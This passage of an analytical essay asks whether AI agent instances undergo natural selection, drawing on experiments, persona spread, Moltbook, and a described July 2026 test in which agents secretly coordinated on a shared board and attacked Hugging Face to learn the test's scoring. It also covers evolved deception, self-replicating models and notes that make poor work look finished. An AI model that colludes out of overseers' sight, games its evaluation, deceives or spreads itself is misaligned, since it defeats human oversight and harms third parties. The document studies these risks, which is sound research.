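change in average = (S − P) + ½(N − S)

Selection causes the first part of the change, and newcomers modifying what they read causes the second. For example, if the population gives 50 percent on average, its survivors 52 and an equal number of newcomers 56, the average rises by four points, two from selection and two from modification.

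Selection and mutation may both have contributed to the difference between the models. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's most successful run and two of GPT-4o's best run, but Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak. Claude's newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous. These mutation biases could therefore explain most of the difference between the models.

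The formula can't settle this, because the survivors may change how much they donate. An agent whose strategy is to match others' generosity will donate more in a generous population, even if the strategy's wording stays the same. Vallinder and Hughes propose comparing the newcomers' strategies against a fixed set of other agents. Another test would be to choose the six survivors at random. If Claude's populations still became more generous, selection wouldn't be needed to explain the increase.

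These agents also knew, unlike those in the arithmetic market, that the best-performing half would survive. A newcomer could look at six strategies with their scores and work out a better one. This resembles the inherited learning in Lo and Zhao's model.

The weights also affected how agents used new options. In another version of the game, donors could punish a recipient by giving up some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Cooperation improved in more of the Claude runs. Gemini agents punished others in about 14 percent of encounters, and their populations became much poorer.

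### Users who copy successful users

When a fleet of agents serves many customers, the customers may do the selecting. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copied their more successful peers. Each user's assistant ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and its prompt gave it a selfish or collective attitude with words such as "opportunistic" or "altruistic".

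The researchers first had every model write 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, and then turn them into short programs. The programs played the games with no language model running. In the public goods game, players chose whether to keep their money or pay into a fund that doubled and was divided equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, players harvested a shared resource that could run out.

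After several games, each user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's settings with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(π_other − π_own))

The two values of π are the users' payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the payoffs were equal, a user copied the other half the time, and even the largest possible difference raised that probability only to 73 percent. Selection was therefore weak in each generation, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

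With groups of 64 players, selfish assistants took over in all three games. The table lists their share of all users near the end, followed by the share held by collective assistants with the same model.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8% and 1% | 5% and 1% | 38% and 9% |
| Gemini | 16% and 2% | 6% and 1% | 14% and 5% |
| GPT | 65% and 8% | 80% and 7% | 29% and 6% |

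The two figures in each cell compare different prompts on the same weights, so they are relevant to a fleet running one model. Selfish assistants were more common in every cell. Cells in the same column also differ in weights, so GPT's large share in the first two games, for example, reflects competition between models.

Group size had a large effect. With groups of four, collective assistants made up 40 percent of users in the public goods game and 56 percent in the shared resource game, but 18 percent in the collective risk game. Willis and colleagues think collective assistants can spread in small groups because these sometimes consist entirely of collective assistants, which then do so well together that other users copy them. In the shared resource game, the players' total earnings were 91 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best with groups of four, and 15 percent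 with groups of 64.

Mutation bias can't explain these results, even though there was no neutral run for comparison. The software, not a language model, made the random changes, and it was equally likely to switch an attitude in either direction. Without selection, about half of users should therefore have ended up with selfish assistants, but in the larger groups 81 to 91 percent did, averaged over 100 runs.

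Inheritance was limited to the two settings. A user who changed either one received a random program from the set for the new combination, not the other user's successful program. An unusually clever selfish program therefore influenced later programs no more than any other selfish program that earned its user as much.

The simulation also doesn't show what would happen if all users had the same model. Part of the selfish assistants' success may have come from playing against programs written by other models. Willis and colleagues ran separate tests with a single model, in which they varied the mix of attitudes without any copying. A group's earnings generally fell as selfish programs became the majority, but those tests don't show which attitude users would have copied.

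### Change that only looks like selection

A population of agents can also change greatly without selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract, and each has private information about its real skills, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who compares those claims with the facts. After a session, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions once.

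When the prompt didn't mention deception, GPT-5 won 6 percent of contracts before the rewrite and 48 percent after it. The share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. The other five models changed in the same direction. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means that rare alternatives can't spread once a whole population uses it.

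But the experiment has no population in which a rare alternative could spread. No agent is removed for losing or copied for winning. Each agent has exactly one successor, its own revised version, so all the change comes from learning within a lineage.

Selection also might not have had the same effect. Before the rewrites, agents already made false claims in at least 84 percent of sessions but won at most 12 percent of contracts. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, agents lied in a larger share of their turns but won hardly any more often, so copying the winners at that stage might not have favoured heavier lying.

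Honest strategies did well in some of the guided versions. When the researchers asked agents to learn them, Gemini won every contract in the original setting. But deceptive strategies transferred more easily to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won every time with a deceptive strategy and 67 percent of the time with an honest one. To find out which kind would spread, researchers could start with a mixture of honest and deceptive instructions, replace losing instructions with copies of winning ones, and compare the result with random replacement.

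Conformity can look even more like selection, because one variant may replace another almost completely. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents with the same weights choose between two opposing opinions, A and B. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's opinion and asked which opinion it supported. Agents didn't remember earlier steps, including their own last answer.

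Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the answers well in almost all cases. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference for A.

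Suppose β is 2 and h, the preference for A, is 0.1. If the group is evenly divided, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the others support B, it chooses A only 4 percent of the time. A group that starts with a large majority for B can therefore keep that majority, even though its members lean towards A. With β at 2, this can happen as long as h is below about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues observed this with 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. When the agents started evenly divided between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex, they moved towards self-identification. When 90 percent started with biological sex, nearly all the agents held that opinion at the end of virtually every run. In another test, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion. The original agents switched to that opinion and kept it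 after the added agents were removed.

The same 50 agents remain throughout such a run, and none has offspring. Counting opinions instead, as we counted notes earlier, doesn't work either, because each agent responds to the whole list, so a new answer doesn't descend from any particular earlier one. The answers also fail Godfrey-Smith's test for heredity, since an answer resembles its supposed parent no more than it resembles any other answer. The list persists, but it is part of the agents' shared environment.

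This lets us tell the two processes apart in a real fleet. If instances follow a habit because they can see that most others do, they should return to the model's own preference when that information is hidden. If they inherited the habit through separate memory files, they should keep it.

### When the weights change too

Selection can also act on behaviour that ends up in the weights. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B explore simulated computer networks and write code to free up storage space, a goal stated in the system prompt. The training software kept records only of attempts that produced a net gain in space, fine-tuned the original model on those records, and used the new version for the next round.

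In one lineage, which trained on the data from all earlier versions, the average space gained per run rose from 3.7 to 17.0 gigabytes after the first fine-tune. Progress was then slower and less regular, with the seventh version reaching 28.7 gigabytes and the thirteenth only 23.8. In a second lineage, each version trained only on data from the previous three, so an old technique could survive only if recent versions were still using it.

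In this system, only some actions enter the training data, and the next version tends to repeat them. The process therefore has variation, inheritance and selection, but it doesn't operate among instances of one version, because they all have the same weights and each new version completely replaces the last. Many unhelpful steps can also hitchhike into the training data, because every step in a successful attempt receives equal credit.

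Dodgson and colleagues contrast their method with training on rewards, because freed space could store copies of the agent or its data. In the experiment, though, training software applied a rule the researchers had chosen. A neutral version would fine-tune on the same number of randomly chosen records, to separate the benefit of keeping successful actions from the benefit of more practice with the task.

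Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied models that produce their own offspring. Most were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Each model can recite a computer program. When the surrounding software runs this program, the program builds a new model and trains it to recite the same text. The recitation involves random choices, so it sometimes contains errors, which act as mutations.

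Hintze checked directly whether offspring inherit changes in a parent's text. In one model's text, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment that the program ignored. All 20 of that model's offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. The arithmetic market lacks this kind of parent-offspring evidence, although Hintze's check concerns a single harmless change.

A population of 100 models then competed. Each had the same amount of computing and could use whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. The ancestor was a deliberately poor replicator that copied its text exactly only 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations, the average was 92 percent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

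In an earlier attempt, Hintze had selected parents only for how fast they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation, and the population died out in the next because those offspring couldn't reproduce. As in the token market, selecting for low resource use had damaged something that the selection rule ignored.

Separate experiments followed single lineages and showed how material decays when selection doesn't act on it. In one lineage, 26 of the 100 facts stored in its text changed over 300 steps. In another, selection acted on instructions for catching falling blocks in a simple game. Those instructions became perfect after 107 steps, while parts of the copying program deteriorated.

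These populations differ from a fleet because every model has its own program and separately trained weights. The method also requires a lot of computation for larger models. Hintze trained a new copy of Qwen3-0.6B, still a small model by commercial standards, on text the original had generated. Sampling and training took about two days on an H200, a powerful data-centre chip, and the copy regained only about a third of the original's lead over random guessing on benchmarks.

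Copying the weights directly takes much less compute, but exact copies provide no variation. Hintze therefore also tested models whose programs copied their weights with small random changes. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve populations survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that made the changes. From then on, they copied their weights exactly, as happens in an ordinary fleet.

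## Observations of deployed instances

In those experiments, researchers set the rules for copying and could record every copy's parent. Outside the laboratory, copying depends on users, engineers and the instances themselves, and an observer usually sees only what someone has posted. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show text passing between instances on a large scale, but evidence that some kinds of text spread at the expense of others is much harder to find.

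### Personas that users carry between chats

In April 2025, many ChatGPT users began reporting that they had "awakened" a character in the model. They posted on Reddit on its behalf, and eventually the character wrote most of the posts. Adele Lopez described the pattern later that year in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on LessWrong. The characters wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and often got their users to help bring out more characters like them.

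Two kinds of text carried these personas. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this general type. A "spore" is a fuller description of one persona, which lets a user revive it in a new chat or on another company's model. Users published seeds, guides to making spores and sometimes the spores themselves, though most spores were for private use. Nearly all the personas seem to have started in ChatGPT, and users moved many to other models, often at the persona's suggestion.

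Lopez searched by hand through what she calls "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. She gives no count of confirmed cases. Her search could find only people who posted, so it would over-represent personas that urge their users to publish and miss those that keep to private conversation. Personas that spread themselves would therefore look typical even if they were a small minority.

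The number of chats is also so large that many similar personas could appear without any copying. Lopez estimates that people started about 15.8 billion chats with the model GPT-4o between 1 April and 7 August 2025. She assumes that 190 million daily users each opened one chat a day and that 65 percent of chats went to GPT-4o. If one chat in a million produced such a persona unprompted, there would be about 15,800 of them.

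Lopez tested a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half brought out a spiral persona. She thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas unprompted, so the seeds probably did raise the chance on ChatGPT 5. Heredity would also require each new persona to resemble the persona that produced its seed more than it resembles other spiral personas. If every seed brings out much the same character, the seeds are only triggers, and differences between them have no effect that selection could act on.

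Spores are better candidates because they describe individual characters. In a comment on the essay, one user reports condensing a persona into a short "personality sigil" that revived it on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before answering soon dropped the persona. This is one person's recollection, without a blind comparison like the one in the GPT-4o recognition test. Some personas wrote in emojis and alchemical symbols. Lopez showed one such message to several models without its context. Most of their interpretations had a similar gist but very different details, so a persona passed on in such symbols would lose a lot of detail at each step.

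The shared weights could explain much of the similarity. Some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the main themes arose independently in most cases. Another commenter had recorded similar themes in older models, including Llama 2 in 2023. The timing also suggests a change in the model. Lopez found almost nothing before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, just after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. An update can start the same behaviour in a huge number of chats at once, without any chat inheriting it from another.

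It is unclear whether the content of the texts affected how often people copied them, but it plausibly could have. One commenter suggests that users may see sharing these texts as humanitarian aid to sentient beings in trouble. If so, a persona that claims to suffer would gain readers because of that claim. To test this, a researcher would need to compare how often people copied texts with and without the claim, including the many texts that nobody copied, which a search for successful personas would miss.

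### The prediction for late 2026

The prediction that strong selection would split these personas into distinct strains was to be checked in late 2026. Whether there has been enough time depends on how quickly users copied the texts. A variant with a 10 percent advantage takes about 73 rounds of copying to go from one text in 1,000 to half of them. About 78 weeks have passed since April 2025, which would have been enough time with one round a week, but one round a month would have allowed only 18 rounds.

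The few available reports describe a decline. Someone who had tracked a set of these cases checked them again in December 2025 and found only about half still active. A moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum on AI risk, had the impression that the forum was getting a third to a half as many posts of this type as before. Neither person reported new strains for particular sites or audiences.

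This is only mild evidence against strong selection, because a shrinking population has fewer chances to diversify, and new strains may circulate in private channels that a search of Reddit would miss. The decline also followed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. If the personas depended more on that model's weights than on the texts, we would expect them to fade without the model, however readily the texts were copied.

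### Contact between agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, looks like a much better place to find selection. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that users install on their own computers. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), each OpenClaw agent has a memory that builds up across sessions and a personality file, SOUL.md. Users can add skill files from a community-maintained registry. On Moltbook, agents vote on each other's posts, and the votes affect which posts others see. The agents therefore differ, can store what they learn, and get feedback. But they can run on different models, so some of their differences may come from their weights.

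Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether contact on Moltbook changed what agents wrote. The site had over two million registered agents at the time. For each agent with enough posts, the researchers took ten posts in a row and picked out the most and least popular 30 percent. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. A program turned each post into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, so that the researchers could measure distances between posts. They defined an agent's net progress as

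NP = Δ_bottom − Δ_top

Here Δ_bottom is the change in the agent's distance from its least popular posts, and Δ_top is the change in its distance from its most popular ones. An agent that learned from votes would move away from the first group and towards the second, which would make NP positive.

An agent's subjects can also change for reasons other than popularity, so NP needs a baseline. Li and colleagues made one by shuffling the votes among the ten posts and recalculating NP. Shuffling removes only the link between content and popularity and leaves the agent's writing unchanged. The real NP values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones.

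A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If that post had influenced the agent, the agent's later posts should have been closer to it in meaning. On average they were no closer, and the results were much the same for random posts from the same day. The agents at the centre of the network also kept changing, so no small group dominated it for long.

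If these results are right, natural selection fails here because heredity is missing. Votes can give a post more readers, but those readers don't go on to write similar posts. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's writing mostly reflects its underlying model and its starting prompt.

The tests could still miss some kinds of copying. An agent could save one useful instruction from a post without visibly changing the general meaning of its own posts. The researchers also tracked short phrases and found that new ones kept appearing while old ones vanished. But they counted each phrase once a day, no matter how many agents used it, so a phrase that spread from one agent to thousands would hardly have affected the totals.

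*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined posts that tell other agents to do something. Such posts were common, and the potentially risky ones were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. If those replies deter readers, they would slow the spread of risky instructions. But the study didn't use records of what agents did, so it can't show whether a reader carried out an instruction, stored it in memory or ignored it.

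### The file that every agent reads

The clearest case of a spreading file on Moltbook involves little copying between agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joins the site by installing a skill, which contains an instruction to add a line to the agent's list of recurring tasks. The agent then fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows them, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

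If thousands of agents start behaving alike, the reason may be that they all receive the same instruction file. Because every agent gets the same version, the file provides no more heredity than a shared system prompt. The site's owners can also change every agent's instructions within half an hour, and an observer who saw only the posts could easily mistake the result for a habit spreading from agent to agent.

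The line in the task list keeps an agent coming back, which selection would favour. But new agents get the line from the site's skill file and don't need an existing agent to pass it on. According to *Form Without Function*, agents get no reward for taking part, so a popular agent has no obvious way to turn its popularity into more running time or more copies.

Skills in the registry are a more promising place to look for selection, because there are many of them and users choose which to install. In about ten weeks, contributed skills helped OpenClaw grow from a WhatsApp relay into a program that could use at least 15 messaging services, browse the web and control household devices. Some skills presumably spread because they worked well, while others may have spread because their authors advertised them or because they arrived first. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using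 total installations. They would need to know which skills users saw but didn't install, and which older skill each new one came from.

### How much of the activity is human

People own these agents, write their prompts and can tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people intervene. An agent left to itself runs on a schedule and posts at fairly regular intervals, whereas people prompt it at irregular times. Timing was irregular for 36.9 percent of the agents that posted.

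A 44-hour shutdown of the site made it possible to check the method. Owners had to log some agents in again afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7 percent had irregular timing.

An interruption like this changes the mix of active agents, but the change may mostly reflect who owns them rather than anything the agents could pass on. If so, the population would score low on Godfrey-Smith's S, the degree to which success depends on a member's own features.

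Timing is imperfect evidence, though. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or miss its slot because its owner's laptop was shut or the account had run out of tokens. The 36.9 percent could therefore include agents that nobody was steering. Regular timing shows that software triggered the post, but the owner may have chosen the subject in the prompt weeks earlier.

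This also affects the results on contact, because Li and colleagues treat everyone on Moltbook as an autonomous agent. If people directed a sizeable share of the posts, their choices would have diluted any influence agents had on one another.

### The July 2026 message board

The best evidence of inheritance between instances comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared part of OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of these then attacked the AI company Hugging Face to try to learn how the test was scored.

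*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on one internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so almost the whole fleet shared the same weights.

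One exchange is a clear example of directed transmission. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked the first agent for its notes, and the first agent sent a file of findings. The second agent called the first its predecessor and skipped a check that the notes described as done. The second agent then became a central coordinator. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

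The format of the messages is also good evidence of inheritance. The founding agent began its first message with "zz", and later agents did the same so consistently that the investigators could use those letters to find messages among 20 million stored entries. The known messages on a different board, which other agents had started earlier that day, didn't begin that way. The shared weights made all these agents likely to leave messages but evidently didn't determine the prefix, so later agents must have picked it up from what they read. The main board had no competing prefix, so selection could not have favored one prefix over another.

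The spread of mailboxes was closer to a contest between variants. On 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages and announced this on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. A few agents wrote to this mailbox. Several hours later, a third agent looked at another agent's mailbox, reasoned that it would be easier to read than the main list, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

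In that one case, an agent clearly copied the convention because it was useful, so the copying did depend on the variation. It is uncertain how typical this was. Two agents invented mailboxes independently within five hours, which suggests that instances of this model do so readily, and many of the later mailboxes may not have been copied either. The investigators also don't report how many agents saw a mailbox and kept using the old method.

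The attack on Hugging Face spread even faster. Once one agent had shown that a promising method worked, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Most of this growth came from agents that were already running and switched projects after reading the board, much as agents in the conformity experiment switched opinions. Treating each hour as a generation would make this switching look like extremely strong selection.

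How long an agent ran had little to do with its habits. Each had a set budget, and early on 12 July a large group, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early to gain information for the others. Selection would work against this trait if only an agent's own survival mattered, but the information and the messages asking others to do the same stayed on the board after the agent had gone.

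Texts outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 13 July, after a mix-up over who had posted what, some agents began to sign their messages with a code that proved authorship. At least 19 agents had joined the scheme by the end of that day. A later group of agents discovered the board and learned to sign their own messages from the ones they found there, though the investigators didn't follow this group.

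Training is a rival explanation for the board itself. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the first notes between agents to training runs in May. On 6 July it moved to a fresh system, which erased the board that had developed since May. Agents created new boards on 8 July, and the agent behind the main new board knew of no earlier one, so copied text can't easily explain why the boards returned. However, OpenAI states that it had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use. If agents that used the notes did better in training, training could have built the habit into the weights, and every instance would then have had it from the start.

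The new board worked differently from the old one, which suggests that the model had at most a general tendency to look for other agents, rather than a stored method to repeat. The tendency may also have come from elsewhere, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. Researchers could check this by giving the same test to a version of the model saved before May. If its agents set up a board just as quickly, the earlier notes probably made little difference.

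The investigators received transcripts mainly of agents that had used the board, so they couldn't compare those agents with the tens of thousands that hadn't. They also relied on other AI agents to read most of the material, and found that these agents made errors.

### Agents that pay their own way

Some people are trying to build agents that earn money, buy their own computing and start copies of themselves. Such agents would be an unusually direct test of natural selection among instances, because an agent that failed to cover its costs would stop and one that made a profit could pay for more copies. Its success would therefore depend partly on its own behaviour. If the copies ran on the same weights but inherited different prompts or memories, they would closely resemble the agents in the arithmetic market, except that their income would come from real customers instead of the researchers'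 payment rule.

Reliable figures on how many of these agents exist, how long they last and how many copies they start are hard to find. A few publicised examples wouldn't be enough to estimate them, because owners are more likely to publicise agents that survive. Observers would also need to know who pays for each agent, because an agent whose owner quietly covers its losses can survive and spread habits that would otherwise have bankrupted it.

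### What an observer would need to record

An observer would first need lineage records to measure selection in any of these populations. For every note, skill or persona text, the records would show which earlier texts its author had read, which it had copied from and what had changed. The texts alone aren't enough, because two instances with the same weights may write the same sentence independently. OpenAI's transcripts came close to this standard because they showed what agents had read before they wrote.

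The observer would also need copy counts for each variant, including variants that left no copies. Suppose that texts with some trait leave an average of 1.1 copies each and texts without it leave an average of 1, with the usual random scatter. A researcher would need about 1,650 texts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference in a single round at the conventional 5 percent significance level. One text from each of the 1,200 agents on the message board would be too few, even with perfect records. Observing several rounds would help, but texts that share an author or a reader aren't fully independent, so the researcher would need more of them.

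The third requirement is a neutral baseline, like the shuffled votes on Moltbook. With a full family tree, a researcher could keep every copying event as it happened and randomly reassign the trait among the original texts. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often a trait with no influence on copying spreads as far as the real one did. This would help identify lineages that spread by luck, like those that misled us in the neutral market.

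Shuffling doesn't control for hitchhiking or the pull of the weights. Those need the two checks described earlier: changing only the trait in some of the texts, and counting how often instances produce the trait without having seen the text. Providers and operators could do both with the logs and models they already have. Outsiders who see only public posts would need access to the original model to do either for GPT-4o's personas.

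## Whether developer control makes this breeding or natural selection

The providers and operators who hold those logs also control much of the copying. A provider decides which weights run, while an operator writes the system prompt and decides which memory folders to reuse. This looks more like dog breeding than natural selection. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether the difference makes evolving AI safer. They mostly discuss whole models or AI systems in general, so applying their arguments to instances of one model takes an extra step.

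### From competition to selfishness

Dan Hendrycks began the current debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich summarise it in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), his argument starts from the claim that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. Companies and governments also want to beat their rivals, so they will adopt the most effective agents. Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Natural selection has usually made animals selfish. It favours altruism only in certain circumstances, such as kinship or expected reciprocity, and he doubts that these will hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

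*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI can act selfishly without a selfish motive, for example by helping people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, which reduces people's control over them.

This definition is easy to apply to a fleet. A note that leads instances to ask for longer runs gets them more running time at the operator's expense, whatever they intend. The argument that competition leads to selfishness is harder to apply, because when one company's model loses customers to another's, all its instances lose work together, whichever notes they read. Competition would affect the mix of notes mainly through the operators. For example, an operator who needs to cut costs might copy the folders from the fastest projects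 and stop checking what they contain.

### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that the conditions don't specify who or what selects, and that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on the answer. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately, then discussed people who change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like, and then turned to selection in nature.

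Lewontin's conditions hold in all of these cases, but the results differ. Selection that nobody directs tends to favour self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, because these help almost any organism leave descendants. Breeders can select for the opposite. People have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Breeders have also deliberately made some fighting dogs vicious.

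Boudry and Friederich follow Godfrey-Smith in treating Darwinian processes as a matter of degree, and they place AI development far from the clearest cases. Engineers design many of the changes instead of relying on copying errors, and they borrow improvements from each other's systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop and release. A population counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army, for example, might breed one to kill.

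By this test, a fleet's weights are fully domesticated, because ordinary instances neither copy nor change them. So are system prompts that only the operator can edit. Memory notes are only partly domesticated. In the software firm, engineers choose which folder to copy to a new project, but between those choices instances choose which notes to add, reword or drop. The engineers may also select notes unintentionally when they copy a folder they have never read.

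Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classifies methods that repeatedly vary and select system prompts as domesticated evolution, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction. By that standard, the arithmetic market was domesticated too, but agents in its token version became less accurate although nobody had selected for mistakes.

Boudry and Friederich accept that breeding can have unintended results. Potato breeders, for example, have sometimes produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene. An operator who controls reproduction can choose the selection rule, but the rule may still favour something the operator doesn't want.

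Competition might also leave developers with little real choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition between companies, because customers and regulators demanded safety. Legal settlements over security failures in the Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque, but they see no reason why either problem would favour selfishness.

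The aviation example depends on investigators tracing each accident to its cause. When a project run by an AI fleet fails, the operators will rarely learn which of 200 lines of notes contributed. The failure then counts against the whole folder, and a harmful note is no more likely to be removed than the useful ones beside it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment without such control. Boudry notes in Quillette's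 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that this resembles his and Friederich's distinction between domestication and blind evolution.

The two sides disagree mainly about how secure the breeder's control is. Szathmáry and his colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where he works. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that they agree breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but an evolvable AI could still escape it.

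*Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving robots, had already described one form of central control. A single reproduction centre would build all new robots, limit how many it made each day and test them before release. Operators could stop evolution by shutting the centre down.

A provider that keeps its weights on its own servers already runs something like this centre for the weights. Notes have no equivalent, because any instance with write access can produce a new variant, and users can paste it into another company's model. Complete control over notes would require a person to approve every change to memory, which would remove much of memory's convenience.

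In a commentary in the same journal, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the trio's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can itself go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by testing their behaviour, which can miss rare, catastrophic failures. Deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, could also give AI systems leverage over people. The trio cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws without authorisation. Because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the danger is obviously close.

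In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers the point about testing by noting that dog breeders judged animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model can't deceive in the biological sense, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no intentions either, but the genes for those markings become more common if the deception works. Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

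Engineers can read notes, so they can inspect what instances inherit as well as how they behave. But this is hard in practice, because 1,000 folders with 200-line indexes hold up to 200,000 lines, and the effect of a line isn't always clear from its wording.

Boudry's argument about deception holds for the weights, which stay the same whether or not an instance misleads its user, but not for notes. If a note leads an instance to make poor work look finished, and engineers copy the folder for that reason, the deception spreads the note, just as the moth's deception spreads its genes, although the instance gains nothing.

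In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop, and list five properties to assess. The table applies these properties to the hypothetical software firm.

| Property | In the software firm |
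|---|---|
| Agents replicate or start new instances by themselves | Limited: engineers open projects, though a session may start helpers |
| Prompts, memories, tools or adapters persist and pass on | Yes, through copied folders |
| Something varies them | Yes, instances rewrite the notes |
| Rewards, markets or survival select among them | Yes, engineers reuse folders from successful projects |
| Agents can reach outside systems | Depends on the tools they have |

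Most of the evolutionary loop is present in the firm, even though no instance can copy the model. The firm is a breeder, but it leaves much of the variation to the instances and often selects without reading the notes.

### How bodies restrain their cells

Animals have a similar problem inside their bodies. Cells divide, mutate and die, so a cell that divides faster than its neighbours can produce a growing lineage at the body's expense, as happens in cancer. Several features of the body keep selection among these cells weak or limit its consequences.

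One is a separate germ line, which in mammals and many other animals splits off from the other cells early in development. A mutation in a liver cell may spread through the liver, but the animal's young can't inherit it, so the effects of selection among liver cells end when the animal dies.

Most animals also begin life as a single cell. All the cells of the new body therefore start with nearly the same genes, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. A harmful mutation in the fertilised egg will be in every cell, so the cells carrying it have no healthy neighbours to outcompete. The mutation will tend to disappear if it makes the whole animal less likely to reproduce.

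Policing suppresses some of the variation that arises later. Cells with badly damaged DNA often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some abnormal cells. Similarly, honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

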